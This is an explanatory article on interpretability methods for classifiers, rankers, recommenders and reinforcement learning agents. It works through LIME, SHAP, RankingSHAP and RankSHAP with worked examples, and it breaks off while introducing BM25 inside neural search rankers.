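# Interpretability for ranking, recommendation and reinforcement learning systems

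## What explanations of classifiers assume, and how rankers, recommenders and agents differ

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine learning model produces its outputs. Researchers developed most of its methods for classifiers, models that take one input (a photograph, a sentence, a loan application) and return a label or a score. Many systems that people use every day work differently. A search engine returns an ordered list. A recommender picks items for one person based partly on what other people did. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it faces next. Researchers have often explained these systems by adapting classifier methods, which rely on assumptions that hold for classifiers but can fail for other systems.

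### One refused loan

Suppose a bank runs a neural network on each loan application. The network outputs a probability of repayment, and the bank lends when that probability exceeds 0.5. One applicant, with an income of £30,000 and a fair amount of debt, gets 0.30 and no loan. (All probabilities in this example are fictitious.)

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which gets these numbers from a simple stand-in model. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the results, with copies closer to the real application counting for more. In symbols, it looks for the linear model g that makes

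$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

small, where f is the network, x the application, z an altered copy, z′ a list of which features that copy keeps, and π_x(z) a weight that shrinks as z moves away from x. A cap on the number of features keeps the result readable. The coefficients of g are the explanation. The idea is that even a very curved function looks roughly straight from close up. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that sometimes it doesn't, and then there may be no faithful linear explanation to find.

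LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced them with a rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payout among players. In their version, SHAP, the features are the players. Out of a set F of features, feature i gets

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

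Here S ranges over all subsets of the features other than i, and v(S) is the network's expected output when only the features in S are known. The bracketed term is the change in that expectation when feature i also becomes known. The fraction weights the subsets so that φ_i is i's average contribution over every order in which the features could become known. The function v is the attribution's value function, which returns the single number whose change the formula divides among the features.

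Suppose the network's average output over all applicants is 0.60. Knowing only this applicant's income changes the expected output to 0.45, knowing only the debt changes it to 0.55, and knowing both changes it to 0.30. Income then contributes −0.15 if it is added first and −0.25 if it is added after debt, for an average of −0.20. The same calculation gives debt −0.10. The two contributions add up to the whole drop from 0.60 to 0.30, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that only Shapley values have this property and two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature whose contribution grows when the model changes never gets a smaller value. However, the proof takes v as given, and the same formula returns different values for a different v.

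Exact computation requires evaluating every subset of the features, so software usually approximates. A common shortcut fills in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones, so the model can end up scoring applicants who could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with forty years in the same job.

Explanations of image classifiers are naturally shown as pictures. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed saliency maps by taking the derivative of one class's score with respect to every pixel and plotting its size. Bright spots mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most, and finding them takes only one backward pass through the network. The same derivative can be computed for income and debt, but it measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. If the network treats all incomes below £40,000 alike,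 the derivative at £30,000 is zero even though the low income caused the application to be rejected.

The applicant may care more about what to do next. A counterfactual explanation is a smallest change to the input that would change the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Giving this explanation doesn't require understanding the network's internals. But finding the smallest change requires deciding how a £15,000 raise compares with, say, paying off a credit card. Wachter and colleagues leave the distance measure open. They think several different counterfactuals will often be more useful than the single nearest one, and that it matters which variables a person can change.

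Probes and activation patching examine the network's internals. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from the network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. One could probe the loan network for whether the applicant is self-employed, even if the form has no box for it. A probe that does well shows that the activations carry the information. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that this doesn't show the network uses the information, because the probe's success is only a correlation. That success may even reflect the probe more than the network, since a flexible probe can memorise its training data. One check that Belinkov reviews is to retrain the probe on randomised labels and see how much worse it does.

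Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on one input, saves an activation, then runs the model on another input and replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying a layer's activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run pushes a language model's answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. For the bank, the pair would be a refused application and an accepted one that differ only in income.

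Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the loan network approves only when an income signal and a debt signal are both favourable, and both are unfavourable in a refused run. Restoring the income signal alone would leave the output unchanged, even though the network's decision depends on that signal. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as evidence that the relevant information is elsewhere, but that conclusion would be wrong in a case like this.

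### Faithful or merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which the literature often conflates. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. If the bank added a text generator, trained on old letters from loan officers, that printed "income too low for the amount requested" under a refusal, the sentence might be entirely believable, but nothing would tie it to the network's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation could mistake that explanation for the model's reasoning.

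Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only its plausibility. Anyone who could judge its faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same argument to measuring how well users perform when given an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with this system because the more plausible highlights accompany correct answers, but none of the highlights would accurately explain the model's behavior.

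Researchers instead run tests that a faithful explanation ought to pass. In an erasure test, they delete the features with the largest attributions and check that the output changes. These tests make assumptions of their own. Erasure, for example, assumes that features contribute more or less independently of each other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests are proxies and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already abandoned a yes-or-no verdict in favor of asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

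### Four assumptions

The methods above work smoothly on a loan decision because four things are true, or nearly true, of it: the output is one number, each input can be explained separately, the features mean something to the reader, and the decision ends with the output.

LIME fits its linear model to the probability of one class; with several classes, Ribeiro and colleagues explain each separately. The Shapley formula divides a change in one number among the input features, and a saliency map is the derivative of one score. Even for a classifier, someone has to choose which number to explain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that LIME could equally target the logit, the unbounded score behind the probability, but its coefficients would then describe something further from the final decision. When Simonyan and colleagues generated typical images for a class, they used the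 raw class score because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

The applicant's score of 0.30 depends on the form and a fixed network. The other applications made that day don't affect it, so one can explain this refusal without mentioning any other.

People reading an explanation can understand inputs such as income and debt, but often not the inputs of a modern network. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore describe the altered copies in terms a person can follow, such as whether a word or a patch of an image is present, regardless of what the network itself takes in. These terms must be rich enough to explain the model's behavior. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which can't be explained by the presence or absence of patches.

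Finally, the thing to explain is complete once the network has returned 0.30. Even the counterfactual about £45,000, which is advice for the future, assumes that the bank will still be using the same network when the applicant returns after a raise.

### Rankers

A ranker takes a query and a set of candidates, scores each candidate, and sorts them by score. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) notes that a ranking function could in principle be any rule for ordering items, but that most search engines score and sort.

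Classifier attribution methods can be applied to the score a ranker gives a document, but explaining that score does not by itself explain the document's rank. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example for the query "can you do yoga from a chair". The top five documents score 9.37, 9.34, 9.31, 9.31 and 9.29, and the fourth is a buying guide to yoga ball chairs. An attribution for the buying guide would show which of its words raised its score to 9.31, but its rank depends on differences of a few hundredths or less between its score and the others. If the ranker doubled every score, every Shapley value would also double, but the order of the list would not change.

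The output that matters in ranking is an order, and n candidates have n! possible orders. Anand and colleagues distinguish explanations by how much of the order they cover. A pointwise explanation covers one item's score, a pairwise explanation covers why one item ranks above another, and a listwise explanation covers the whole list. Classifier methods work nearly unchanged for pointwise explanations. EXS, an explainable search system, treats the top k documents as relevant and the rest as irrelevant, then applies LIME as though the ranker were a classifier. A pairwise explanation can also use a single number, the difference between two scores. Listwise attribution has no such ready-made number, which is the main difficulty in explaining, for instance, a biased ranker of job candidates. If an outsider can see only the order, as with most public search engines, there is no score for LIME to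 fit.

Explaining inputs one at a time also stops working for rankers, because a document's position depends on the other documents being ranked. Removing the top result moves every document below it up one place, even though their scores haven't changed.

Working with orders requires a way to compare them. Kendall's tau does it by counting pairs. A pair of items is concordant if both orders put the same item first, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n items,

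$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)}$$

which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) measures how well a ranking matches relevance grades, which typically come from human judges. An item with grade y at rank r contributes (2^y − 1) / log₂(1 + r), so the same item counts for less further down the list. NDCG is the sum of these contributions divided by the highest sum any ordering could reach.

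For example, three items A, B and C with grades 2, 1 and 0 have gains of 3, 1 and 0. NDCG multiplies the gains at ranks 1, 2 and 3 by 1, 0.63 and 0.5. The best order, A B C, totals 3 + 0.63 = 3.63. The order B A C totals 1 + 3 × 0.63 = 2.89, so its NDCG is 2.89 / 3.63 = 0.80.

| Order | Kendall's tau against A B C | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| A B C | 1 | 1 |
| A C B | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| B A C | 0.33 | 0.80 |
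| C B A | −1 | 0.59 |

Swapping two adjacent items changes Kendall's tau by the same amount at the top of a list as at the bottom. In the ten-item example of *Enforcing Katz and PageRank Centrality Measures in Complex Networks* (2024), three swaps of adjacent items bring tau to 0.87, and would do so anywhere in the list. This is awkward for search, since few people read to the bottom. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) describes how two rankings can look almost identical in their top items and still have quite a low tau. Some variants, such as the average-precision tau described in *Learning to Rank Scientific Documents from the Crowd* (2016), put more weight on the top.

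Even the fully reversed list above gets an NDCG of 0.59. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the logarithmic discount, the NDCG of every ranking function tends to 1 as the number of items grows, although NDCG can still distinguish substantially different rankers. An NDCG of 0.95 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a poor ranker would get on the same data. The score also depends on the choice of gain. If the gain were the grade y itself instead of 2^y − 1, B A C would get 0.86.

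In work on explanations, NDCG measures how well the ranker performs, while tau can test an explanation's faithfulness by comparing the ranker's list with the list one would reconstruct from the explanation alone.

### Recommenders

A recommender usually scores and sorts too, so the trouble with orders carries over. The new trouble is where the score comes from. In one common design the system learns a vector of numbers p_u for each user and q_i for each item from a large record of who watched, bought or liked what, and the score is the inner product of the two:

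$$\hat{r}_{ui}=\sum_k p_{uk}\,q_{ik}$$

Other designs compute the user's vector afresh from a list of recent actions. The parameters that do the computing still come from everybody's behaviour.

Suppose Ana gets a recommendation for a documentary about beekeeping, and her history contains two gardening programmes. Are they the reason? In part. Their influence runs through item vectors that lie close together because thousands of strangers watched both gardening and beekeeping programmes. Delete the gardening programmes from Ana's history, and the documentary's score probably falls. Delete the strangers from the training data, and it probably falls as well, with Ana's history untouched. An attribution over Ana's history leaves the strangers out altogether, so explaining her input by itself gives an incomplete account in a way that explaining the loan application by itself did not. (The bank's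 network also learned from past borrowers, of course. But its inputs were facts such as income, which mean the same thing without those borrowers, whereas an item's vector is hardly anything but a summary of other people's behaviour.)

Counterfactuals become ambiguous for the same reason. "If Ana had not watched the gardening programmes" can mean removing them from the trained model's input or retraining the model on data without them. The two methods may give different answers, and retraining takes far more compute.

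The features are also a problem, because the individual numbers in an item's vector have no names and nobody chose what they should stand for. Ana's past actions are easier to use in an explanation because she recognises them. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned features, can help researchers look for nameable concepts inside the model. The system's output also affects its later decisions. What it shows Ana today limits what she can click on, and her clicks become part of the history it uses to make tomorrow's recommendations.

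### Agents

A reinforcement learning agent chooses its outputs for their consequences. The standard formal description of this setting is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines it with four components: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a) that gives a number for taking action a in state s, and a transition function p that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

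A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses. It may assign one action to each state, or a probability to each action. The agent learns a policy that makes its expected return as large as possible, where the return is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$$

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the future fades. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under the policy π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following π afterwards. They are linked by

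$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

so that an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads.

A robot at a junction can turn left for an immediate reward of 4, which ends the episode, or turn right for nothing on the first two steps and 10 on the third. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, turning right is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so a robot that maximises its return turns right. With γ = 0.5, turning right is worth only 2.5, so the robot turns left. The camera image at the junction is the same in both cases. A saliency map might highlight the right-hand corridor, but the robot goes there because of a reward two steps beyond the junction and a discount factor that isn't in the image.

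A method could also explain the probability of the chosen action, the state value, the chosen action's value, or the gap between that value and the runner-up's. Explaining each one answers a different question. Simonyan and colleagues' point about classes applies to actions too, since the probability of turning right can go up just because turning left got worse.

Unlike loan applications, which arrive separately, an agent's states result partly from its own earlier actions. An agent with a memory may also act on something that is no longer visible. When the input is a video game screen, individual pixels mean little to someone reading the explanation. Counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues define them, hold every other variable constant, but changing one part of a game state in this way can produce a position that no sequence of moves would reach. Saulières remarks that counterfactual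 explanations are under-represented in work on agents.

That survey sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain a single action in a given state, a particular sequence of interactions, or the whole policy. Only explaining a single action is much like explaining a loan refusal, and even then the reward has no counterpart in the loan application. Two agents can take the same action in the same state while pursuing different rewards, so the action alone is not enough to tell them apart. Sometimes the reward comes from a second network, a reward model trained on human comparisons, which also has to be explained.

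## Explaining the order of a list: a biased ranker of job candidates

An employer who lets a machine rank job applicants may want to know whether it favours graduates of certain universities. In *RankingSHAP*, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) built a small ranker with this bias and checked which explanation methods would reveal it. They wrote the ranker's rules by hand, so they knew roughly what a good explanation should show, which nobody would know for a ranker that had learned from real hiring decisions.

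Each candidate has five features: whether they meet the job's minimum requirements, their experience, their skills, their final grade and their university. Experience and skills run from 0 to 1. The ranker rescales the grade to the same range, using the grading scheme of the candidate's university, and adds the three numbers. It multiplies the total by 0.7 for graduates of one university. It also multiplies the total by 0.1 for candidates who don't meet the requirements, which practically puts them at the bottom of the list. Graduates of another, favoured university are exempt from this second penalty.

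University therefore affects the score in three ways, one of which is legitimate. The score has to take account of where a grade comes from, because 1 is the best grade in the paper's German scheme and the worst passing grade in its American one. An employer who found out that university matters would not yet know that the ranker is biased.

### From scores to orders

A smaller ranker shows why explaining each candidate's score isn't enough. Its score is 2r + e, where r is meeting the requirements and e is experience. (The numbers are invented.) Ada, Ben and Cleo all meet the requirements, so r = 1. Their experience is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives scores of 2.9, 2.6 and 2.2. Hiding a feature means replacing it with a background value, here 0.5 for both features.

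Pointwise SHAP applies the Shapley formula to one candidate's score at a time. Because the score is a plain sum, r gets 2 × (1 − 0.5) = +1.0 for every candidate, while e gets +0.4 for Ada, +0.1 for Ben and −0.3 for Cleo. Requirements get by far the largest attribution, but they raise all three scores by the same amount, so they don't affect who comes first.

A listwise attribution instead divides up a number that describes the whole order. Take Kendall's tau between the original order and the order that results from hiding features, with tied pairs counting as zero:

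| Features kept | Scores of Ada, Ben, Cleo | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0 |
| r | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0 |
| e | 1.9, 1.6, 1.2 | 1 |
| r and e | 2.9, 2.6, 2.2 | 1 |

Adding e raises tau by 1 whether or not r is already there, so e gets 1. Adding r never changes tau, so r gets 0. These values correctly explain why Ada ranks above Ben and Ben above Cleo.

RankingSHAP does this for any ranker:

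1. Pick a subset of features to keep, and draw one candidate from a set of background data.
2. For every candidate on the list, overwrite the other features with that background candidate's values.
3. Run the ranker on the altered candidates and sort them.
4. Reduce the new order to one number, for example its Kendall's tau with the original order.
5. Hand that number to ordinary SHAP software as if it were the model's output. The software repeats the procedure for many subsets and background candidates, and works out each feature's share.

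Step 2 works because the whole list shares one mask. A hidden feature has the same value for every candidate, so it can no longer distinguish between them.

The rule for breaking ties can change a feature's attribution even when the ranker and the candidates stay the same. When every feature is hidden, all the candidates are identical, so something else has to decide their order. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues, 2026) studies similar attributions for database tables and breaks ties by row number. Under that rule, if the table lists Ada, Ben and Cleo in that order, tau is 1 for all four subsets and experience gets 0. If the table lists them in reverse order, experience gets 2.

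### Five lists of candidates

Heuss and colleagues compared RankingSHAP with Kendall's tau, pointwise SHAP, and greedy selection. Greedy selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that contributes most, up to a maximum of two. It does not give the features weights. The background data were 100 random candidates. The scores in the table below follow from the candidate data in the paper's appendix.

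| Query | Ranker's order, with scores | Greedy selection | Pointwise SHAP | RankingSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | two qualified (2.18, 1.67), one unqualified (0.21) | picks neither requirements nor university | requirements highest, university positive | requirements highest, university positive |
| Nepotism | unqualified graduate of the favoured university (2.27), then the three above | picks university, not requirements | university high, requirements low | university high, requirements low |
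| Qualified | three qualified (2.37, 2.18, 1.67) | leaves out requirements | requirements still high | requirements near zero |
| International | German (2.60), American (2.37), Dutch (2.10), one unqualified (0.21) | university no higher than on the average query | university no higher than on the average query | university higher than on the average query |
| Negative bias | two qualified (2.18, 1.67), graduate of the penalised university (1.59), one unqualified (0.21) | university no higher than on the average query | university no higher than on the average query | university higher than on the average query |

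In the qualified query, as in the case of Ada, Ben and Cleo, every candidate meets the requirements, but pointwise SHAP still rates meeting them as the most important feature. In the negative-bias query, the graduate of the penalised university has the best record of the four candidates, with a total of 2.27 before the penalty, but the penalty moves them from first place to third. Of the three methods, only RankingSHAP detected this drop.

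Heuss and colleagues judged each method against their own rough expectation of which features should matter. Five features have only 32 subsets, so they could have calculated the exact values for the chosen background data.

A high value for university also doesn't mean that the ranker is biased. If all the candidates are given an American university and their other features stay the same, the penalised candidate in the negative-bias query moves up to first place, two of the six pairs change order, and tau falls from 1 to 0.33. In the international query, the same change makes a German 1 look like a bare pass and a Dutch 8 look spectacular, so the top three reverse and tau falls to 0. This is only one of the comparisons in the Shapley average, but here the legitimate use of university changes the order more than the discrimination does.

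Heuss and colleagues recommend comparing attributions across queries and then looking more closely at the odd ones. An auditor who does this finds different grading schemes in the international query and, in the nepotism query, a candidate at the top of the list who doesn't meet the requirements. The method can point an auditor to a query worth examining, but the auditor still has to know about grading schemes to tell the two cases apart.

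### The top of the list, one candidate, or a group

Changing the number in step 4 changes what the explanation is about. Heuss and colleagues call this number the listwise explanation objective and suggest several. For explaining the top k, they suggest Kendall's tau restricted to pairs that include a top-k candidate. For explaining one candidate's position, they suggest how far that candidate moves from their original rank. For comparing two groups, they suggest the relative positions of the groups' members. They leave to future work whether a group objective can detect unfairness.

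The single-candidate objective would probably serve the graduate of the penalised university best. This candidate comes first when everyone on the list is given the same university, whichever of the paper's five it is, but third with the real universities, so university moves them down two places. An unsigned distance would also be 2 for someone who had moved up two places, so it would help to keep the sign, as Standke and colleagues do when they define a row's change of position.

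The choice of objective also affects how hard the attributions are to compute. For a ranker that adds up weighted columns of reasonably small whole numbers, Standke and colleagues prove that exact attributions for Kendall's tau, or for one row's position, take polynomial time however many columns there are. Computing exact attributions for whether a row makes the top k is #P-hard when k is not fixed, which in practice rules out an efficient exact algorithm. Sampling still gives an approximation in every case they consider.

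### Three other methods

EXS (Singh and Anand, 2018) is a search system that applies LIME to rankers. LIME needs a class probability, and EXS offers two ways to make one besides the yes-or-no cut-off at the top k. The first divides the altered document's score by the top document's score, and the second uses a number that falls steadily as the altered document moves down the ranking.

EXS can also explain why document A ranks above document B. It sets the cut-off at B's score, so that LIME finds the words that keep A above B. To explain the whole list, it adds up each word's weights over the top k documents and presents the totals as the ranker's interpretation of the query. Singh and Anand try this on the query "Rail Strikes" with a neural ranker and a collection of news stories. In the resulting explanation, "transport" and "union" count towards relevance, while "also" and "for" count against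 it. They offer only examples like this one as evidence and do not measure faithfulness.

Summing explanations of single documents does not explain their order. *Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) alters the whole list at once and fits a linear model to match the ranker's order. The fitting minimises a smooth substitute for Kendall's tau or NDCG, such as ApproxNDCG, because the original measures jump when two documents swap places and have no useful derivative in between. Rank-LIME also changes features together, as they vary in the training data, which avoids some of the impossible documents that independent changes would create.

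*RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024) also uses Shapley values. Its method has the same structure as RankingSHAP, except that it divides the list's NDCG among the features.

| Method | What it fits or divides | Tested on, in its own paper | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXS | relevance of single documents | news collections; neural rankers | examples only |
| Rank-LIME | smooth ranking losses | MS MARCO, 50 queries; BM25, BERT and T5 rankers | fidelity 0.61, 0.47 and 0.48 on the top 10 |
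| RankingSHAP | Kendall's tau with the original order | MQ2008 and MSLR-10k; decision-tree ranker | top 3 features out of place by 0.1 and 0.7 ranks on average |
| RankSHAP | NDCG | MS MARCO and Robust04, 250 queries; BM25, BERT, T5 and Llama 2 rankers | fidelity 0.56 to 0.63 on the top 10 |

MS MARCO contains real queries to the Bing search engine and passages that might answer them, and Robust04 contains news articles. BM25 is a classic formula based on matching words. BERT, T5 and Llama 2 are language models that other researchers had trained further to score relevance. For each pair of query and document, MQ2008 has 46 precomputed features and MSLR-10k has 136, with no text for the ranker to read.

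### What the fidelity figures measure

Heuss and colleagues used about 65,000 samples to estimate each feature's true attribution, which they defined as a Shapley value of Kendall's tau, the same quantity RankingSHAP estimates. They then checked how well each method ordered the features. For the three most important ones, RankingSHAP was off by 0.1 ranks on average on MQ2008 and 0.7 on MSLR-10k. Pointwise SHAP was off by 2.7 and 24.1, and the better version of Rank-LIME by 1.2 and 13.2. The experiment shows that RankingSHAP estimates this quantity well with far fewer samples and that explaining scores is a poor substitute for it, but not that the quantity is the best explanation of a list.

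The Rank-LIME and RankSHAP papers use a different test, which they call fidelity. Multiply each document's features by their attributions, add up the results, sort the documents by the totals, and compute Kendall's tau with the ranker's own order. For the BERT ranker on MS MARCO, the RankSHAP experiments gave these figures:

| Documents in the list | EXS | Rank-LIME | RankingSHAP | RankSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
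| 10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

RankSHAP also came first for every other ranker and list length. These numbers call for caution because Rank-LIME ran in a weak setting, which altered one feature at a time and used a loss called NeuralNDCG. In the original Rank-LIME experiments, that setting reached 0.41 on the BERT ranker, while altering groups of features and using ApproxNDCG reached 0.49 (0.47 in that paper's main comparison). The samples of queries differ, but the stronger setting might well have beaten RankingSHAP's 0.45.

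Chowdhury and colleagues also give RankSHAP's average lead over the best competitor as 25.78%, and elsewhere its lead over RankingSHAP as 16.7%. RankingSHAP is the best competitor throughout, and the average lead in their own table is about 30%. RankSHAP's twelve figures for the BERT and T5 rankers are also the same to two decimals on MS MARCO and on Robust04, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

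The test doesn't fit listwise Shapley values very well. If the small ranker's score is 2r − e instead, experience counts against a candidate and Cleo comes first. Experience still determines the whole order, so its listwise attribution is still +1. But ranking the candidates by their features multiplied by the attributions puts Ada first and Cleo last. The fidelity is −1, the worst possible, even though the Shapley value is exactly right. Using NDCG in place of tau would give the same reversal. Both methods measure how much a feature matters to the order, but not whether it raises or lowers a candidate's score. The problem is probably milder for text, where most of the words that matter to a search ranker raise a document's score.

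*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, and concludes that the choice of test is not neutral. The proof is about models with a single score, but the listwise methods seem to have a similar problem, since each paper that introduced one chose its own test and found that its own method performed best. As of 2026, there seems to be no independent comparison of all four methods. Standke and colleagues are independent of both Shapley-based methods, but they studied computational complexity and did not run such a comparison.

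Chowdhury and colleagues also tested RankSHAP on people. Thirty participants each saw ten sets of five passages, with a bar chart of word attributions from a randomly chosen method. They had to put the passages in the ranker's order and guess the query. GPT-4 scored how close each guess was to the real query.

| | Random | EXS | Rank-LIME | RankingSHAP | RankSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order (Kendall's tau) | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
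| Query guess (0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Even random charts led to a tau of 0.23, presumably because people can often tell which passages belong together. The four real methods did much better. The 19.1% lead that the paper reports for RankSHAP over the strongest baseline on the ordering task is its lead over Rank-LIME. RankingSHAP was a stronger baseline, and RankSHAP's lead over it is 0.04, or about 8%. In a list of five, swapping two neighbours changes tau by 0.2, so 0.04 equals one such swap in every five answers. With roughly 60 answers per method, this is weak evidence for preferring one to the other. The gap in guessing the query is larger, but a chart that includes words for the topic would help with that task even if the ranker used those words quite differently.

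### The dispute over axioms

Chowdhury and colleagues recommend RankSHAP mainly for a theoretical reason. They adapt the Shapley axioms to rankings by means of a function V that gives every order a number:

- Rank-efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference between V with all features and V with none.
- Rank-missingness: a feature that never changes V gets zero.
- Rank-symmetry: two features that always change V by the same amount get equal attributions.
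- Rank-monotonicity: if a feature adds at least as much to V in one ranker as in another, for every subset of the other features, its attribution in the first ranker is at least as high.

In their analysis, RankSHAP satisfies all four axioms, while EXS, Rank-LIME and RankingSHAP satisfy none. Heuss and colleagues had claimed that RankingSHAP does satisfy them, reasoning that a ranker followed by Kendall's tau is a function with one output, so the axioms that hold for SHAP also hold for RankingSHAP.

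The small example supports Heuss and colleagues. If V is Kendall's tau with the original order, the attributions 0 and 1 add up to the full change in tau, and r, which never changes the order, gets zero. Shapley's theorem applies to any V that returns a number. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that RankSHAP satisfies its axioms by applying that theorem directly, and the same proof would work with tau in place of NDCG.

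If V is NDCG, RankingSHAP's attributions do fail to add up to the total change in V. When the three candidates' scores are used as their relevance, with the paper's linear gain and tied candidates in random order, hiding all the features lowers the expected NDCG only from 1 to 0.97. RankSHAP attributes this entire 0.03 drop to experience, whereas RankingSHAP's attributions add up to 1. But RankSHAP would fail in the same way if V were tau. The two methods divide different numbers, so neither method's attributions can be expected to add up to the other's total.

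The case against RankingSHAP also rests on a misdescription of it. Write π for the original order, π_S for the ranker's order when it has only the features in S, and w(S) for the weight SHAP gives to that subset. RankingSHAP looks for a linear function g, whose coefficients are the attributions, that minimises

$$\sum_S w(S)\,\bigl[\tau(\pi,\pi_S)-g(S)\bigr]^2$$

Chowdhury and colleagues analyse something else:

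$$\sum_S w(S)\,\bigl[\tau(\pi_S,g(S))\bigr]^2$$

In their formula, g produces an order, and the sum is smallest when that order has no correlation with the ranker's, which is undesirable in an explanation. Their argument about missingness has a similar flaw. Kendall's tau compares pairs of documents, so adding an irrelevant feature doesn't change the number of pairs and can't shift tau in the way they suggest.

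NDCG violates another requirement from Chowdhury and colleagues, that V never fall when a document becomes more relevant and the order stays the same. If two documents have relevance 1 and 0, in that order, NDCG is 1. Raising the second document's relevance to 2 lowers NDCG to 0.86, because a better order is now possible. DCG, the version without normalisation, satisfies the requirement. The violation makes no difference when explaining a single list, since the relevances stay fixed and NDCG is then just DCG divided by a constant.

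### Quality and order

The axioms don't determine which V to use, and the choice matters more than the dispute suggests. NDCG measures how well a list matches someone's relevance grades. Suppose a recruiter prefers less experienced candidates and grades Ada 0, Ben 1 and Cleo 2. The ranker's order has an NDCG of 0.62, while a random order would average 0.81. With these grades, RankSHAP gives experience a value of −0.19, because using it makes the list worse. RankingSHAP gives it a value of 1, because experience accounts for the entire order. Both values are correct, but an employer who wants to know why Cleo came last needs the one from RankingSHAP.

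The difference could do harm when the ranker is biased. If the relevance grades come from past hiring decisions that favoured one university, a ranker that also favours it will get a higher NDCG. RankSHAP would then attribute an improvement in the list to the university feature, but an auditor wants to know whether the ranker relies on that feature unfairly.

In their experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues mostly avoid human grades, which are often unavailable, and take relevance from the ranker's own scores for the unaltered documents. If the scores were recomputed after each masking, every list would be in perfect order by its own scores and NDCG would always be 1. With the scores fixed, the original list has an NDCG of 1, and other orders score lower the more they differ from it, especially near the top. NDCG here measures similarity to the original order, so RankSHAP becomes a version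 of RankingSHAP with a different objective. An employer who interviews only the first few candidates might reasonably prefer NDCG to plain Kendall's tau, for the same reason that Heuss and colleagues suggest restricting tau to the top k.

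## Inside a neural search ranker: does it compute BM25?

Listwise attributions can show that a word matters to the order of a list, but not what the ranker does with that word. To find that out, researchers have to look at the ranker's internals. Search is a good place to try this because search engines long ranked documents with hand-written formulas. If a neural ranker has learned something like one of those formulas, researchers at least know what to look for.

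Lu, Chen and Eickhoff argue in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (2025) that one widely used ranker computes a version of the BM25 formula that also counts words of similar meaning. The ranker is a cross-encoder, a network that reads a query and a document together and outputs one relevance score. The conference version of the preprint is *Pathway to Relevance* (2025).

### BM25

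BM25 scores a document by adding up a contribution from each word of the query:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_i \text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f_i\,(k+1)}{f_i+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

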